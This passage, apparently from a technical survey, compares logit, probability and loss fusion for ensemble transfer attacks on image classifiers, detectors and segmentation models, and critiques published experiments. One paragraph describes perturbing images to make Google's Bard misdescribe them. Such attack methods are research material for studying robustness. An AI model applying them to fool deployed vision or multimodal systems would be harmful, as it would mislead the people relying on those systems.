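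The description also doesn't specify which gradient each Adam update used. It may have been the surrogate's term in the gradient of the fused loss, or the gradient of a loss computed for that surrogate alone, in which case the attack would be closer to loss fusion. The code doesn't settle the question, because Liu and colleagues wrote in its README that they would add the ensemble models later.

Even the surrogates did not always give the chosen label. VGG-16 gave it for 97% to 99% of the images whenever it was among the surrogates, but the other networks gave it for only 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues took this to suggest that "there is no direct supervision to mislead any individual model in the ensemble". The objective does allow one surrogate to remain unfooled. If three of four surrogates are certain of the chosen label, the averaged probability is already 0.75, and a fourth that gives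 the label almost no probability contributes almost no signal, which can hurt a targeted attack. But the separate updates complicate this explanation, because Adam would have amplified even a faint signal from the fourth model. Conflict between the models' updates may also have played a part.

### Present-day uses

Researchers still average probabilities when the ensemble itself is the target. *Learning from Peers* (2025) defines an ensemble's output as the mean of its members' softmax outputs and trains the members on adversarial images crafted with the ensemble's gradient. This is white-box training of a defence, so there is no hidden model. For transfer, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) still lists predictions as one of the places an ensemble attack can take its gradients from. In 2018, Grefenstette and colleagues defined their own ensembles by averaged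 probabilities, but averaged the two surrogates' logits when they followed Liu and colleagues' procedure to make black-box test images.

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, use averaged probabilities for a different purpose. Their system attacks deepfake detectors, classifiers that label a face image real or fake. It uses three convolutional surrogates to try to make two hidden transformers label a fake image real. Five attack methods each propose a perturbation. Most follow the gradient of the averaged losses, and one uses averaged logits to find influential pixels. The system then uses the averaged probability of "real" to help decide how to mix the five perturbations and which finished image to submit.

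Korgialas and colleagues cite Jensen's inequality to point out that the average loss and the loss of the averaged probability generally differ. Under that inequality, the average loss is always at least as large as the loss of the averaged probability. In the running example, the average loss is 0.214, and the loss under probability fusion is 0.196. Their system also avoids the vanishing signal because it searches for the best mixture by trying random changes and selects the final image by comparing scores, and neither step needs a gradient through the averaged probability.

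## The case for summing losses

Loss fusion works with almost any set of surrogates because it needs only one number from each model, so the models' outputs don't have to match class by class. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) advocate it most clearly in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. They define weighted versions of all three objectives and choose the weighted loss. They call it the "simplest and most generic", and it did at least as well as the other two in their own test.

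There is also a statistical argument for averaging losses. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from the expected loss over all the classifiers an attacker might face. Nobody can compute this, so they give two approximations: the average of the surrogates' losses and the loss of their averaged logits. Only the first is a sample mean, so if the surrogates were random draws from the possible targets, it would be an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for any fixed image. The loss of the averaged logits differs from the average loss by the disagreement term, $\log Z$. This argument has the same limits as the similar one for probabilities. Chen and colleagues don't rely on it. Every attack they compare on classifiers uses averaged logits, which they say perform better.

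### Surrogates with different outputs

Suppose one surrogate has a class for pugs and another only has a class for dogs. Their logits cover different classes, but the attacker can still add the first model's loss for "pug" to the second model's loss for "dog".

Object detectors differ more. A detector outputs a list with one entry for each object it finds in an image, giving the object's category, the coordinates of a box around it and a confidence score. Two detectors may list different numbers of objects in the same image, so there is no obvious way to average their outputs. Their losses also have different parts. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and has a loss for that stage, while the YOLO detectors have no such stage. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) therefore uses a weighted sum of the surrogates' own training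 losses.

A further experiment combined detectors with segmentation models, which label every pixel. With two surrogates of each kind and a perturbation limit of 10, a single perturbation had a success rate of 60% to 70% on both a held-out detector and a held-out segmentation model. Perturbations made only with detectors had little effect on the segmentation model, and those made only with segmentation models had almost none on the detector. However, the attack also queried the held-out models to adjust its weights, so these rates are higher than transfer alone would give.

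Chen and colleagues attacked Google's Bard chatbot using three image encoders as surrogates. They altered each image to maximise the squared distance between the features of the altered and original images, averaged over the three encoders. With the alteration limited to 32, Bard misdescribed 28% of the images.

Losses can always be summed, which makes it possible to combine models such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but equal weights may be a poor choice when the losses differ greatly in size. In targeted attacks, Cai, Tan and Asif found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights and a perturbation limit of 10, the attack fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images and Faster R-CNN on 27.9%. They then divided each loss by its value for the image and target, so that both surrogates began with equal weighted losses. Success on Faster R-CNN rose to 71.1%, while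 success on YOLOv3 fell only to 85.7%. Average success on five held-out detectors rose from about 10% to 28%, without any queries.

This is a strong argument for summing losses when the surrogates' logits or probabilities cannot be averaged. It gives no reason to expect better transfer between ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whose classes already match.

### A weighted sum of separate gradients

The gradient is easy to derive because surrogate $k$'s logits affect only one term of the sum, $w_k(-\log p_k[y])$. The residual is therefore the one that the surrogate would have on its own, multiplied by its weight:

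$$r_k = w_k\,(p_k - e_y), \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{loss}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(x)^{\top}(p_k - e_y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \nabla_x L_k$$

Here $L_k = -\log p_k[y]$ is surrogate $k$'s own loss. Logit fusion uses the same formula with the fused probabilities $q$ in place of $p_k$, and probability fusion uses it with the effective weight $\rho_k$ in place of $w_k$.

For a given image, each surrogate's error signal therefore depends only on its own output. In a targeted attack, if only one surrogate still gives the chosen label almost no probability, its error signal is nearly as large as its full weight. Averaging probabilities would make that signal much weaker.

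The separation also lets the attacker load one surrogate at a time, compute its gradient and add it to a running total. With logit fusion, the attacker needs every surrogate's logits before backpropagating through any of them. Doubling one weight under loss fusion doubles that surrogate's contribution and leaves the others unchanged, unless the attacker rescales the weights to sum to 1. Under logit fusion, the same change alters $q$ and therefore every surrogate's residual.

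BASES, a method by Cai, Song and colleagues, adjusts the surrogates' weights using the target's scores. It starts with 20 equally weighted surrogates, crafts an image and submits it to the target. If the image fails, BASES crafts one image with a surrogate's weight slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered, then keeps the weight that gives the lower loss on the target and moves on to another surrogate. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, success rose from 54% on the first query to 96% within 50 queries. Because BASES needs the target's scores, it is not a pure transfer attack. The same search could also run on averaged logits or probabilities, so its success is only weak evidence for loss fusion.

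Separate gradients also let the attacker see where surrogates conflict. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) design a painted texture that hides a car from object detectors. They first measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of candidate detectors and choose surrogates whose gradients differ most. During the attack, they divide the texture into small patches. In each patch, they make the surrogates' gradients perpendicular to one another, then give more weight to the models that are hardest to fool.

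They compared this with an equally weighted sum, using one detector and one segmentation model as surrogates. The table gives scores on held-out models, and lower scores mean a more successful attack. Average precision measures a detector's accuracy, and intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a segmentation model outlines the car.

| Held-out model | Measure | Ordinary car | Equally weighted sum | Adjusted gradients |
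| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dino-C | Average precision | 80.7 | 37.4 | 24.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Average precision | 89.8 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| SAN | IoU | 84.4 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| MaskFormer | IoU | 85.1 | 36.6 | 27.1 |

Attacks that use the plain sum of the losses already transfer, but adjusting the gradients improves every score. Advocates of loss fusion can count this as a benefit of having a separate gradient for each surrogate, though it also means that simply adding the gradients is far from the best way to use the surrogates.

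Chen and colleagues found a larger gap when they made a printed-style patch against person detectors. Using YOLOv5 as the only surrogate lowered mean average precision over eight detectors to 36.1, and summing the losses of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 lowered it to 31.5. Their own attack, which updates the patch on one surrogate after another, lowered it to 9.9. The eight detectors include both surrogates, and their attack also searches for flat regions of the loss, so taking the surrogates in turn may explain only part of the gain.

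Some methods that adjust separate gradients still start from averaged logits. The attack of Xiong and colleagues picks one surrogate at random for each inner step and corrects its gradient by the difference between that surrogate's gradient and the ensemble's at the start of the round. These corrections average to zero across the surrogates only if the ensemble gradient is the mean of the separate gradients, as it is when the losses are averaged with equal weights. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless used averaged logits in their experiments, because they considered it established that these work better.

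### Weak signals from confident surrogates

Independent error signals become a weakness in an untargeted attack, because the true-class entry of surrogate $k$'s residual is $w_k(1 - p_k[y])$ in size, which is close to zero when the surrogate is confident and correct.

In the running example, the residual is about (−0.010, 0.009, 0.001) for surrogate 1 and (−0.167, 0.122, 0.045) for surrogate 2, so the confident surrogate receives almost no error signal.

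Unlike probability fusion, loss fusion does not later shift toward whichever model is not yet fooled. The table compares the true-class entries at the start with those at the later point considered above, where the attack has reduced A's probability to 0.6 in surrogate 1 and 0.01 in surrogate 2.

| Method | Start: surrogate 1 | Start: surrogate 2 | Later: surrogate 1 | Later: surrogate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
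| Logit fusion | 0.046 | 0.046 | equal to surrogate 2 | equal to surrogate 1 |
| Probability fusion | 0.012 | 0.135 | 0.39 | 0.016 |
| Loss fusion | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.495 |

At the later point, surrogate 2 already misclassifies the input but still has the larger signal. As a surrogate's probability for the true class falls, its signal grows towards its full weight and stays close to it.

### When one loss keeps growing

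Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a surrogate that is already wrong can keep raising the total. Suppose an attack pushes A's logit 20 below B's in surrogate 2 and leaves surrogate 1 unchanged. Surrogate 2's loss is then about 20 and surrogate 1's is 0.02, for an average of about 10. If the attack instead pushed A's logit 3 below B's in both surrogates, with C far behind, each loss would be about 3.05. The first image has more than three times the average loss of the second, although it fools only one of the two models.

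This also limits the statistical argument. An attacker wants to fool as many possible targets as they can, but a few extremely wrong models can make the expected loss high. Even a perfect estimate of the expected loss could therefore favour an image that fools fewer targets.

The problem arises only when the attacker is trying to raise the loss. In a targeted attack, which lowers the loss, a total close to zero means that every surrogate with a substantial weight predicts the chosen label, because no individual loss can fall below zero.

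### Capping each surrogate's loss

Advocates of loss fusion can repair the untargeted attack by replacing cross-entropy with a capped margin loss. A surrogate's margin is the lead of the true class over the best wrong class, measured in logits:

$$m_k(x) = z_k(x)[y] - \max_{c \neq y} z_k(x)[c]$$

The margin is positive while the surrogate is right and negative once it is wrong. The attacker chooses a cap $\kappa \geq 0$ and minimises

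$$L_{\text{cap}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \max\big(m_k(x),\, -\kappa\big)$$

A surrogate therefore stops contributing once its best wrong class leads the true class by more than $\kappa$. Cai, Song and colleagues mainly use the targeted form, in which the margin is how far the best other class leads the chosen label. They took this loss from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

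Switching to margins and adding the cap solve different problems. The margin keeps a surrogate's signal at full strength even when the surrogate is confident. Until a surrogate reaches the cap, its residual is $w_k$ at the true class, $-w_k$ at the best wrong class and zero elsewhere. In the running example, both surrogates start with the residual (0.5, −0.5, 0).

The cap stops one badly fooled surrogate from making up for another that is still right. For example, one image might have a margin of 4 on surrogate 1 and −20 on surrogate 2, while a second image has −3 on both. Without a cap, the averages are −8 and −3, so an attacker minimizing the average prefers the first image, even though it fools only one surrogate. With $\kappa = 5$, the −20 counts as −5, which raises the first image's average to −0.5, and the attacker prefers the image that fools both surrogates.

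The attacker still has to choose $\kappa$. If it is too low, the attack stops optimizing against a surrogate when the image has barely crossed that model's decision boundary, and a slightly different model may still classify the image correctly. Carlini and Wagner found that transfer success rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. *TREND* (2020) also reports poor transfer at $\kappa = 0$ and better transfer at 30, but with a larger perturbation. Under a fixed limit on pixel changes, a higher $\kappa$ leaves less of the perturbation for the other surrogates. The right value also depends on the surrogates, because a lead of 5 logits is smaller in relative terms in a model with a large logit scale.

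If every surrogate reaches the cap, the gradient is zero. MI-FGSM would then divide by zero, so an implementation must stop at that point or handle the case separately.

There is little evidence that replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss improves transfer from an ensemble. Cai, Song and colleagues found that the two losses performed about equally well, but they tested this on targeted attacks, where cross-entropy does not keep growing once a surrogate is fooled.

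Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, used a similar cap to hide people from detectors. Their loss sums the squared excess of each detection score above −1 over all candidate boxes and surrogates; a positive score counts as a detection. They wanted to avoid wasting the patch's "capacity" on scores that were already low enough. A capped sum does not guarantee better transfer, however. A patch made with YOLOv2 alone reduced the average precision of YOLOv3, a held-out detector, from 81.6 to 18.1. A patch made with both YOLOv2 and a Faster R-CNN model reduced it only to 39.0, about the same as the 40.2 from the Faster R-CNN model alone.

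## Experiments that compare the three directly

Dong and colleagues (2017), Cai and colleagues (2022) and Zhang and colleagues (2024) each tested all three methods on an ImageNet classifier outside the ensemble, with a perturbation limit of 16. Averaging logits transferred best in the experiments by Dong and Zhang and their colleagues, while Cai and colleagues preferred averaging losses. The table gives success rates in percent.

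| Experiment | Goal and loss | Surrogates | Held-out model | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM, 10 steps, 1,000 images | Untargeted, cross-entropy | The other three of the four networks | Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Same | Same | Same | Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Same | Same | Same | Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
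| Same | Same | Same | ResNet v2-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Same, 10 steps without momentum | Same | Same | Average of the four | 57.8 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| Same, one step | Same | Same | Average of the four | 40.1 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MI-FGSM, 10 steps, 10,000 images | Untargeted, cross-entropy | ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121, MobileNet | VGG-19, ResNeXt-50, ViT and Swin together | 82.3 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
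| Cai and colleagues, sign steps without momentum, 100 images | Targeted, margin loss (cross-entropy for probabilities) | 20 networks | VGG-19, with queries | No figure | No figure | "similar or even higher" |

### Four networks and three attacks

Dong and colleagues ran a hold-one-out test on four networks, with equal weights, using three attacks: a single sign step, ten steps without momentum, and ten steps with momentum. Logit fusion had the highest success rate in all 12 held-out cases. On average, it beat probability fusion by 2.7 points with a single step, 7.0 with ten steps and no momentum, and 3.4 with ten steps and momentum. It beat loss fusion by an average of about 3, 8 and 6 points, respectively. Probability fusion beat loss fusion in 11 of the 12 cases and trailed by 0.4 points in the other.

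The single-step attack computes only one gradient, at the original image, so any difference between the methods must come from the residuals. With this attack, logit fusion beat probability fusion by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the held-out model.

The paper describes logit fusion as consistently better on the surrogates too, but there are two exceptions, both with ResNet v2-152 held out. Probability fusion fooled the surrogate ensemble on 99.9% of images without momentum and 99.8% with it, compared with 99.6% both times for logit fusion. The differences are only three and two images in 1,000. Logit fusion still transferred better in the same two tests, by 2.5 and 2.6 points, so its advantage there cannot come from fooling the surrogate ensemble more often.

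The choice of attack mattered more than the fusion method. Loss fusion with momentum averaged 72.6% on the held-out models, almost 15 points more than logit fusion without momentum.

The range of networks was narrow, with three of the four belonging to the Inception family. In all three attacks, logit fusion had its smallest lead over loss fusion when the fourth network, ResNet v2-152, was held out as the target and all the surrogates were Inception networks. The choice of method may matter less when the surrogates are similar, but a single held-out model is too little evidence to establish that. The supplementary tests under a limit on the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) give one ensemble result per attack and do not repeat the comparison.

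### How much of the lead could be chance

With 1,000 images, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If each method had been tested on its own random sample of images, a gap would have to exceed roughly 3 to 4 points to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. With MI-FGSM, logit fusion's lead over loss fusion exceeds that threshold on all four held-out models. Its lead over probability fusion exceeds it on Inception v3 and Inception v4, but is only 2.6 points on the other two models.

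This test is too strict, because both methods were tested on the same images. Only the images on which one method succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. A lead of 2.6 points is 26 images. Suppose that logit fusion alone succeeded on 63 images and probability fusion alone on 37. If the two methods were equally good, the difference between those counts would have a standard error of $\sqrt{63+37} = 10$ images, so a lead of 26 would be unlikely to arise by chance. With more than about 176 disagreements, the same lead would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Dong and colleagues do not report how often the methods disagreed, although two attacks this similar probably agree on most images.

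The 12 wins are also not independent of each other, because they all come from the same images and any two of the ensembles share two of their three surrogates. Testing more images would make the results for these four networks more precise, but would provide little evidence about whether they hold for other networks.

### Newer networks as targets

Zhang and colleagues attacked four convolutional surrogates equally, running MI-FGSM for 10 iterations, and tested the results on four held-out models, two of which (ViT and Swin) are vision transformers. Logit fusion succeeded 82.3% of the time, 8.8 points more than the next best of the three methods. With 10,000 images, each rate has a standard error of less than half a point, so the lead is far too large to be sampling error. The order of the other two methods is less certain because their scores are only 1.1 points apart. The table follows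 the paper's appendix, which ranks probability fusion above loss fusion.

Logit fusion also stayed ahead when Zhang and colleagues tried two modifications on all three methods. The first, gradient alignment, compares each surrogate's gradient with the mean of the others and removes the conflicting part if the two point in opposing directions. With it, logit fusion rose to 83.6% and the other two methods to between 74% and 75%. The second randomly shifts, rotates, rescales or otherwise distorts the image differently for each surrogate. Logit fusion then reached 86.5%, while neither of the others got above 75.0%.

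Each method has a single score for all four targets, so its success rate on the transformers alone is unknown. If this score is a simple average, logit fusion must have fooled ViT and Swin at least 64.6% of the time on average, even if it fooled both convolutional targets on every image. That is near the top of the range that the baseline ensemble achieved on individual transformers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The high rate may be due to the different transformers or to the choice of images. Zhang and colleagues took ten images from each ImageNet class and do not mention removing misclassified ones. If they kept them, images that a target already mislabels could count as successes. This would raise all three scores, so the size of the lead is harder to interpret than its direction.

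The appendix also contains a derivation of the ranking, but it adds little support because its gradient for logit fusion uses the average of the surrogates' probabilities instead of $q$, the softmax of the averaged logits. The evidence for logit fusion here is therefore the measured success rates.

### Attacking the surrogates one after another

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a sequential attack scored highest, at 85.2%. It computes one surrogate's loss, updates the image, and then moves on to the next surrogate, without averaging anything. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, calls this a longitudinal ensemble and lists it as an alternative to logit and loss ensembles. Each step needs much less computation because it uses only one model.

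With MI-FGSM, if $k(t)$ is the surrogate used at step $t$, the accumulated gradient becomes

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L_{k(t)}(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L_{k(t)}(x_t) \rVert_1}$$

A sequential attack divides each surrogate's gradient by its own norm before adding it to the total, whereas loss fusion adds the gradients first and then divides the sum by its norm. With the customary $\mu = 1$, one pass of the sequential attack therefore adds a contribution of the same $L_1$ norm from each surrogate. In the running example, this would give both surrogates contributions of equal norm, while loss fusion gives the confident surrogate a true-class signal about one-sixteenth the size of the other's.

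The sequential attack uses the same separate cross-entropy losses as loss fusion, yet it scored almost 13 points higher. Evidently, attacks based on separate losses can transfer very well when they use those losses differently. One plausible reason is that the sequential attack gives the surrogates' gradients equal norms. However, Zhang and colleagues' printed pseudocode for momentum attacks leaves out the division by the norm, so their code may not have equalised the surrogates' contributions at all. Another plausible reason is that the attack computes each surrogate's gradient after making the changes for the previous one.

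The number of updates may also have differed. The paper sets 10 iterations for every ensemble attack, but an iteration of the sequential attack could mean one surrogate or a full pass through all four. If it meant one surrogate, the sequential attack did better with a quarter of the gradient computations. If it meant a full pass, the computation was equal, but the sequential attack updated the image 40 times instead of 10. The appendix says that the paper's combined attack uses all the models in each iteration, which suggests a full pass.

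Visiting the surrogates in a new random order each time raised the score again, to 87.8%. (The paper's text gives this gain as 1.6 points, although the scores differ by 2.6.) The sequential attack did best in the basic comparison, but adding separate image distortions to logit fusion raised its score to 86.5%, above that of the plain sequential attack.

Other experiments give mixed support for using fewer models at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested their full set of modifications with the stochastic serial attack, which picks a random subset of surrogates in each iteration. Across five defences and two large transformers, this combination averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.6% for their own attack with the same modifications. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, fusing all 20 models at every step beat drawing four afresh each time, but took five times the computation per step.

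Grefenstette and colleagues directly attacked an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks. Raising the mean loss worked slightly better than raising the loss of a randomly selected network, provided that the attack ran for enough iterations. It worked much better than raising only the largest of the four losses. Clipping each network's loss weakened the attack. Their attack kept improving for up to 100 iterations. This is compatible with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, who ran theirs for 10 and argue that attacking one model at a time is more efficient when iterations are limited. Because Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the same networks whose gradients they used, their result does not show which method would transfer better to a hidden model.

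### The experiment that favoured losses

Cai and colleagues compared the three while choosing settings for BASES, the attack that adjusts surrogate weights using the target's scores. They knew that earlier work had favoured logits, but they reported a different result. In the main text, they call the weighted loss's performance "superior" to that of the other two methods. In the supplement, they more cautiously describe its success rate as similar or even higher, and they show the result in a plot without printed numbers.

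The test used only 100 images. At a success rate near 50%, two methods tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the gap to be clear. Using the same images for each method lowers that threshold, but a result described as "similar or even higher" is still weak evidence that averaging losses is better. In the main experiments, attacks on VGG-19 nearly always succeeded within 50 queries, so the methods had little room to differ by the end of the search.

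Because of the queries, this test measures more than transfer. Only the first image, crafted with equal weights, tests transfer alone. After that, a method that is mediocre at transfer can still do well if changing its weights steers the image towards the target. The target was also similar to some of the surrogates, since the 20 included two other VGG networks.

The loss function matters even more for interpreting the result. Cai and colleagues used the margin loss for logit fusion and loss fusion, and this makes the two methods nearly the same at the start. Let $J$ be the class other than the chosen label $y^\star$ with the highest averaged logit, and $J_k$ the corresponding class in surrogate $k$ alone. Before any loss reaches its cap, the residuals are

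$$r_k^{\text{logit}} = w_k\,(e_J - e_{y^\star}), \qquad r_k^{\text{loss}} = w_k\,(e_{J_k} - e_{y^\star})$$

If every surrogate classifies the original image correctly, $J$ and every $J_k$ are the true class, so both methods produce the same residuals and the same first step. In the running example with C as the chosen label, both methods give both surrogates the residual (0.5, 0, −0.5). The methods differ only once the surrogates begin to favour different classes or some of them reach the cap. With cross-entropy, the residuals usually differ from the first step onward.

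The similar success rates of the two methods are therefore expected here and do not contradict the results that Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues obtained with cross-entropy. The comparison with probability fusion is harder to interpret because that method used cross-entropy while the other two used margins, so any gap could come from the loss function as well as from the averaging. This is less worrying because the two losses performed similarly in a separate test by Cai and colleagues, but that test did not compare fusion methods.

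Their untargeted results could not have settled the matter either. With 20 equally weighted surrogates and summed losses, the first image already fooled each of three targets more than 94% of the time, so any other method could have improved on that by less than 6 percentage points. An attacker with many varied surrogates may therefore gain little from changing the fusion method in an untargeted attack.

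### Why the results cannot be pooled

Averaging logit fusion's lead across these experiments would be wrong. Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran untargeted attacks with cross-entropy, so we can compare which method came out ahead, but not by how much. Logit fusion led loss fusion by 6.2 points in the first experiment (with momentum, averaged over the held-out models) and by 9.9 in the second. The two experiments used different surrogates, held-out models and image selections, and it is unclear which of these differences made the second lead larger. Cai and colleagues used a different goal, loss function and attack procedure, and changing the goal alone can alter the ranking.

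A setting that suits one fusion method may not suit another. Dong and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1.6 per step. Cai and colleagues used 4.8 because they found that larger steps worked better for their attack. Neither team reports tuning the step size separately for each fusion method.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests with VGG-16 as the only surrogate, better settings raised the average success of the iterated sign method from 36.1% to 51.6%, but raised that of MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, only from 55.6% to 56.7%. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, logit fusion had its largest leads with the attack without momentum, which is also the attack most sensitive to its settings. Its smaller leads with momentum are therefore more reliable evidence of its advantage.

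Results may also depend on the particular ensemble. AdaEA, for example, is an attack that adjusts how much each surrogate contributes as it runs. *BlackboxBench* reports that two of AdaEA's settings depend strongly on the choice of surrogates, so a configuration that works well for one ensemble may work badly for another.

The surrogates in all three experiments were mostly convolutional. Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used no transformers as surrogates, and Cai and colleagues used one among 20. Attackers now have many transformers to choose from, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) builds its ensembles from them. It notes that earlier research concentrated on the surrogates' weights and on the path the attack takes through the ensemble. It instead alters the surrogates themselves by dropping some attention heads, rescaling attention scores and mixing internal features, and it uses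 a search procedure to choose the amounts. An improvement from these changes would not show whether averaging logits, probabilities or losses works best across transformers.

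## Why averaged logits tend to win when any wrong label will do

In the untargeted tests with cross-entropy, averaging logits transferred best on every held-out model that Dong and colleagues tried, and it did best again when Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on newer networks. At a given image the methods differ only in their residuals, so any explanation has to start with them. Zhang and colleagues argue that logit fusion produces a stronger gradient. The residuals also suggest that logit fusion may help by keeping confident surrogates contributing to the attack, and by favouring images that push all the surrogates towards the same wrong class. These last two explanations are inferences from the algebra, and the direct comparisons do not distinguish between them.

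### The argument from gradient strength

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues give the derivative of each method's loss with respect to a surrogate's logits. Let $P$ be the plain average of the surrogates' probabilities for the true class $y$. For surrogate $k$, the true-class entry of the derivative is $p_k[y] - 1$ for loss fusion, $P - 1$ for logit fusion and $(P - 1)\,p_k[y](1 - p_k[y])$ for probability fusion. The factor $p_k[y](1 - p_k[y])$ is always below 1, so it shrinks the entry for probability fusion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that logit fusion has a "much stronger gradient" than both alternatives.

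Of the printed formulas, only the one for loss fusion is right. The logit-fusion formula has $P$ where the derivative has $q[y]$, and it omits the weight $w_k$. In the probability-fusion formula, the leading factor should be $-w_k/P$ instead of $P - 1$. The probability-fusion error is largest late in an attack. If both of two surrogates give the true class a probability of 0.01, the printed formula gives each a gradient entry of size 0.0098, while the correct one gives 0.495.

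The table compares the sizes of the true-class entries at the start of the running example, where the surrogates assign probabilities of 0.980 and 0.665 to class A.

| Method | Printed: surrogate 1 | Printed: surrogate 2 | Printed: total | Correct: surrogate 1 | Correct: surrogate 2 | Correct: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit fusion | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.355 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.091 |
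| Probability fusion | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.135 | 0.148 |
| Loss fusion | 0.020 | 0.335 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.178 |

The printed formulas give logit fusion and loss fusion the same total for any set of surrogates, because $K(1 - P)$ is the sum of the individual terms $1 - p_k[y]$. So even these formulas do not make logit fusion stronger than loss fusion. With the correct derivatives, logit fusion has the smallest total of the three methods.

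Beyond this example, the total true-class signal under logit fusion is no larger than under loss fusion whenever every surrogate gives the true class a probability of at least one half. Averaging the logits produces true-class log-odds at least as high as the average of the surrogates' own log-odds, $\log\big(p_k[y]/(1 - p_k[y])\big)$, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. The sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, is concave where the probability is above one half, so its value at the average log-odds is at least the average of the surrogates' probabilities. Therefore $q[y] \geq P$, and the totals under logit and loss fusion are $1 - q[y]$ and $1 - P$ respectively.

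Logit fusion can produce the larger signal once the attack begins to succeed, though not at the start. Suppose A's probability has fallen to 0.6 in surrogate 1 and 0.01 in surrogate 2, and class C's probability is negligible in both. The total is then 0.89 under logit fusion and 0.70 under loss fusion.

Taking the sign discards the gradient's overall size, so that size cannot explain why logit fusion led in all eight of Dong and colleagues' held-out tests without momentum. With momentum, dividing by the $L_1$ norm also removes the gradient's overall size.

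Strength may have had some effect in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose printed pseudocode leaves out that division. A step with a large gradient would then count for more in the running total than a step with a small one. In the running example, the total signal under logit fusion starts at 0.091 and can grow elevenfold as the attack succeeds, while under loss fusion it starts at 0.178 and can grow less than sixfold. Logit fusion would therefore give more weight to its later steps. But another of their experiments suggests that this weighting makes the attack less successful. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, making the early steps larger and the later ones smaller raised the success of MI-FGSM from 55.6% to as much as 59.9%.

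The size of the ensemble gradient also matters in attacks that add it to another term before taking the sign, because a smaller gradient has less influence on the sum. The inner loop of Xiong and colleagues' attack adds the ensemble gradient to the change in one surrogate's gradient since the start of the round. Neither of the comparisons in which logits performed best used this attack.

### When rounding makes strength matter

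Numerical precision is the remaining exception. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, work out when standard software rounds part of the residual to 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the log-odds of the true class pass about 16.6, the computer rounds that class's probability to exactly 1 and its residual entry to 0. The entries for the wrong classes stay nonzero until the log-odds reach about 88, because a computer can represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. In bf16, a 16-bit format, the true-class entry rounds to 0 at log-odds of about 5.5, which is a probability of only 0.996.

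An untargeted attack on a classifier in this state still raises the wrong classes' logits but no longer lowers the true class's logit. Normalising the gradient cannot restore the missing part that would lower it.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner attacked networks trained by defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network's logits very large. The 32-bit gradients were almost always exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method failed at first. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) reports the same kind of failure in networks that a defence had driven into saturation. A slightly modified sign attack with a more stable gradient estimate was again highly successful. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues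 rescaled the logits according to the gap between the two largest before computing cross-entropy, and reported stronger attacks on three sets of small images. They attribute the gain to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also changes how the residual divides among the wrong classes, which may contribute to the gain.

Rounding is a poor explanation for logit fusion's lead, because it should hurt logit fusion at least as much as the alternatives. Under loss fusion, rounding removes only an entry smaller than one ten-millionth, which the signal from any less confident surrogate would have outweighed. Under logit fusion, one extremely confident surrogate can cause rounding to remove the other surrogates' entries too. Suppose two equally weighted surrogates have log-odds of 30 and 6. The averaged logits then have log-odds of at least 18, so 32-bit rounding removes the true-class entry for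 both surrogates. Loss fusion would still give the second surrogate an entry of about 0.0012, which is large enough for a sign update.

### A confident surrogate keeps its share

Equal residuals are a more likely explanation. At the start of the running example, the ratio of surrogate 1's true-class entry to surrogate 2's is 1 to 1 under logit fusion, about 1 to 11 under probability fusion and about 1 to 16 under loss fusion. Surrogate 1 is the confident, correct one, and only logit fusion gives it substantial weight in the first step.

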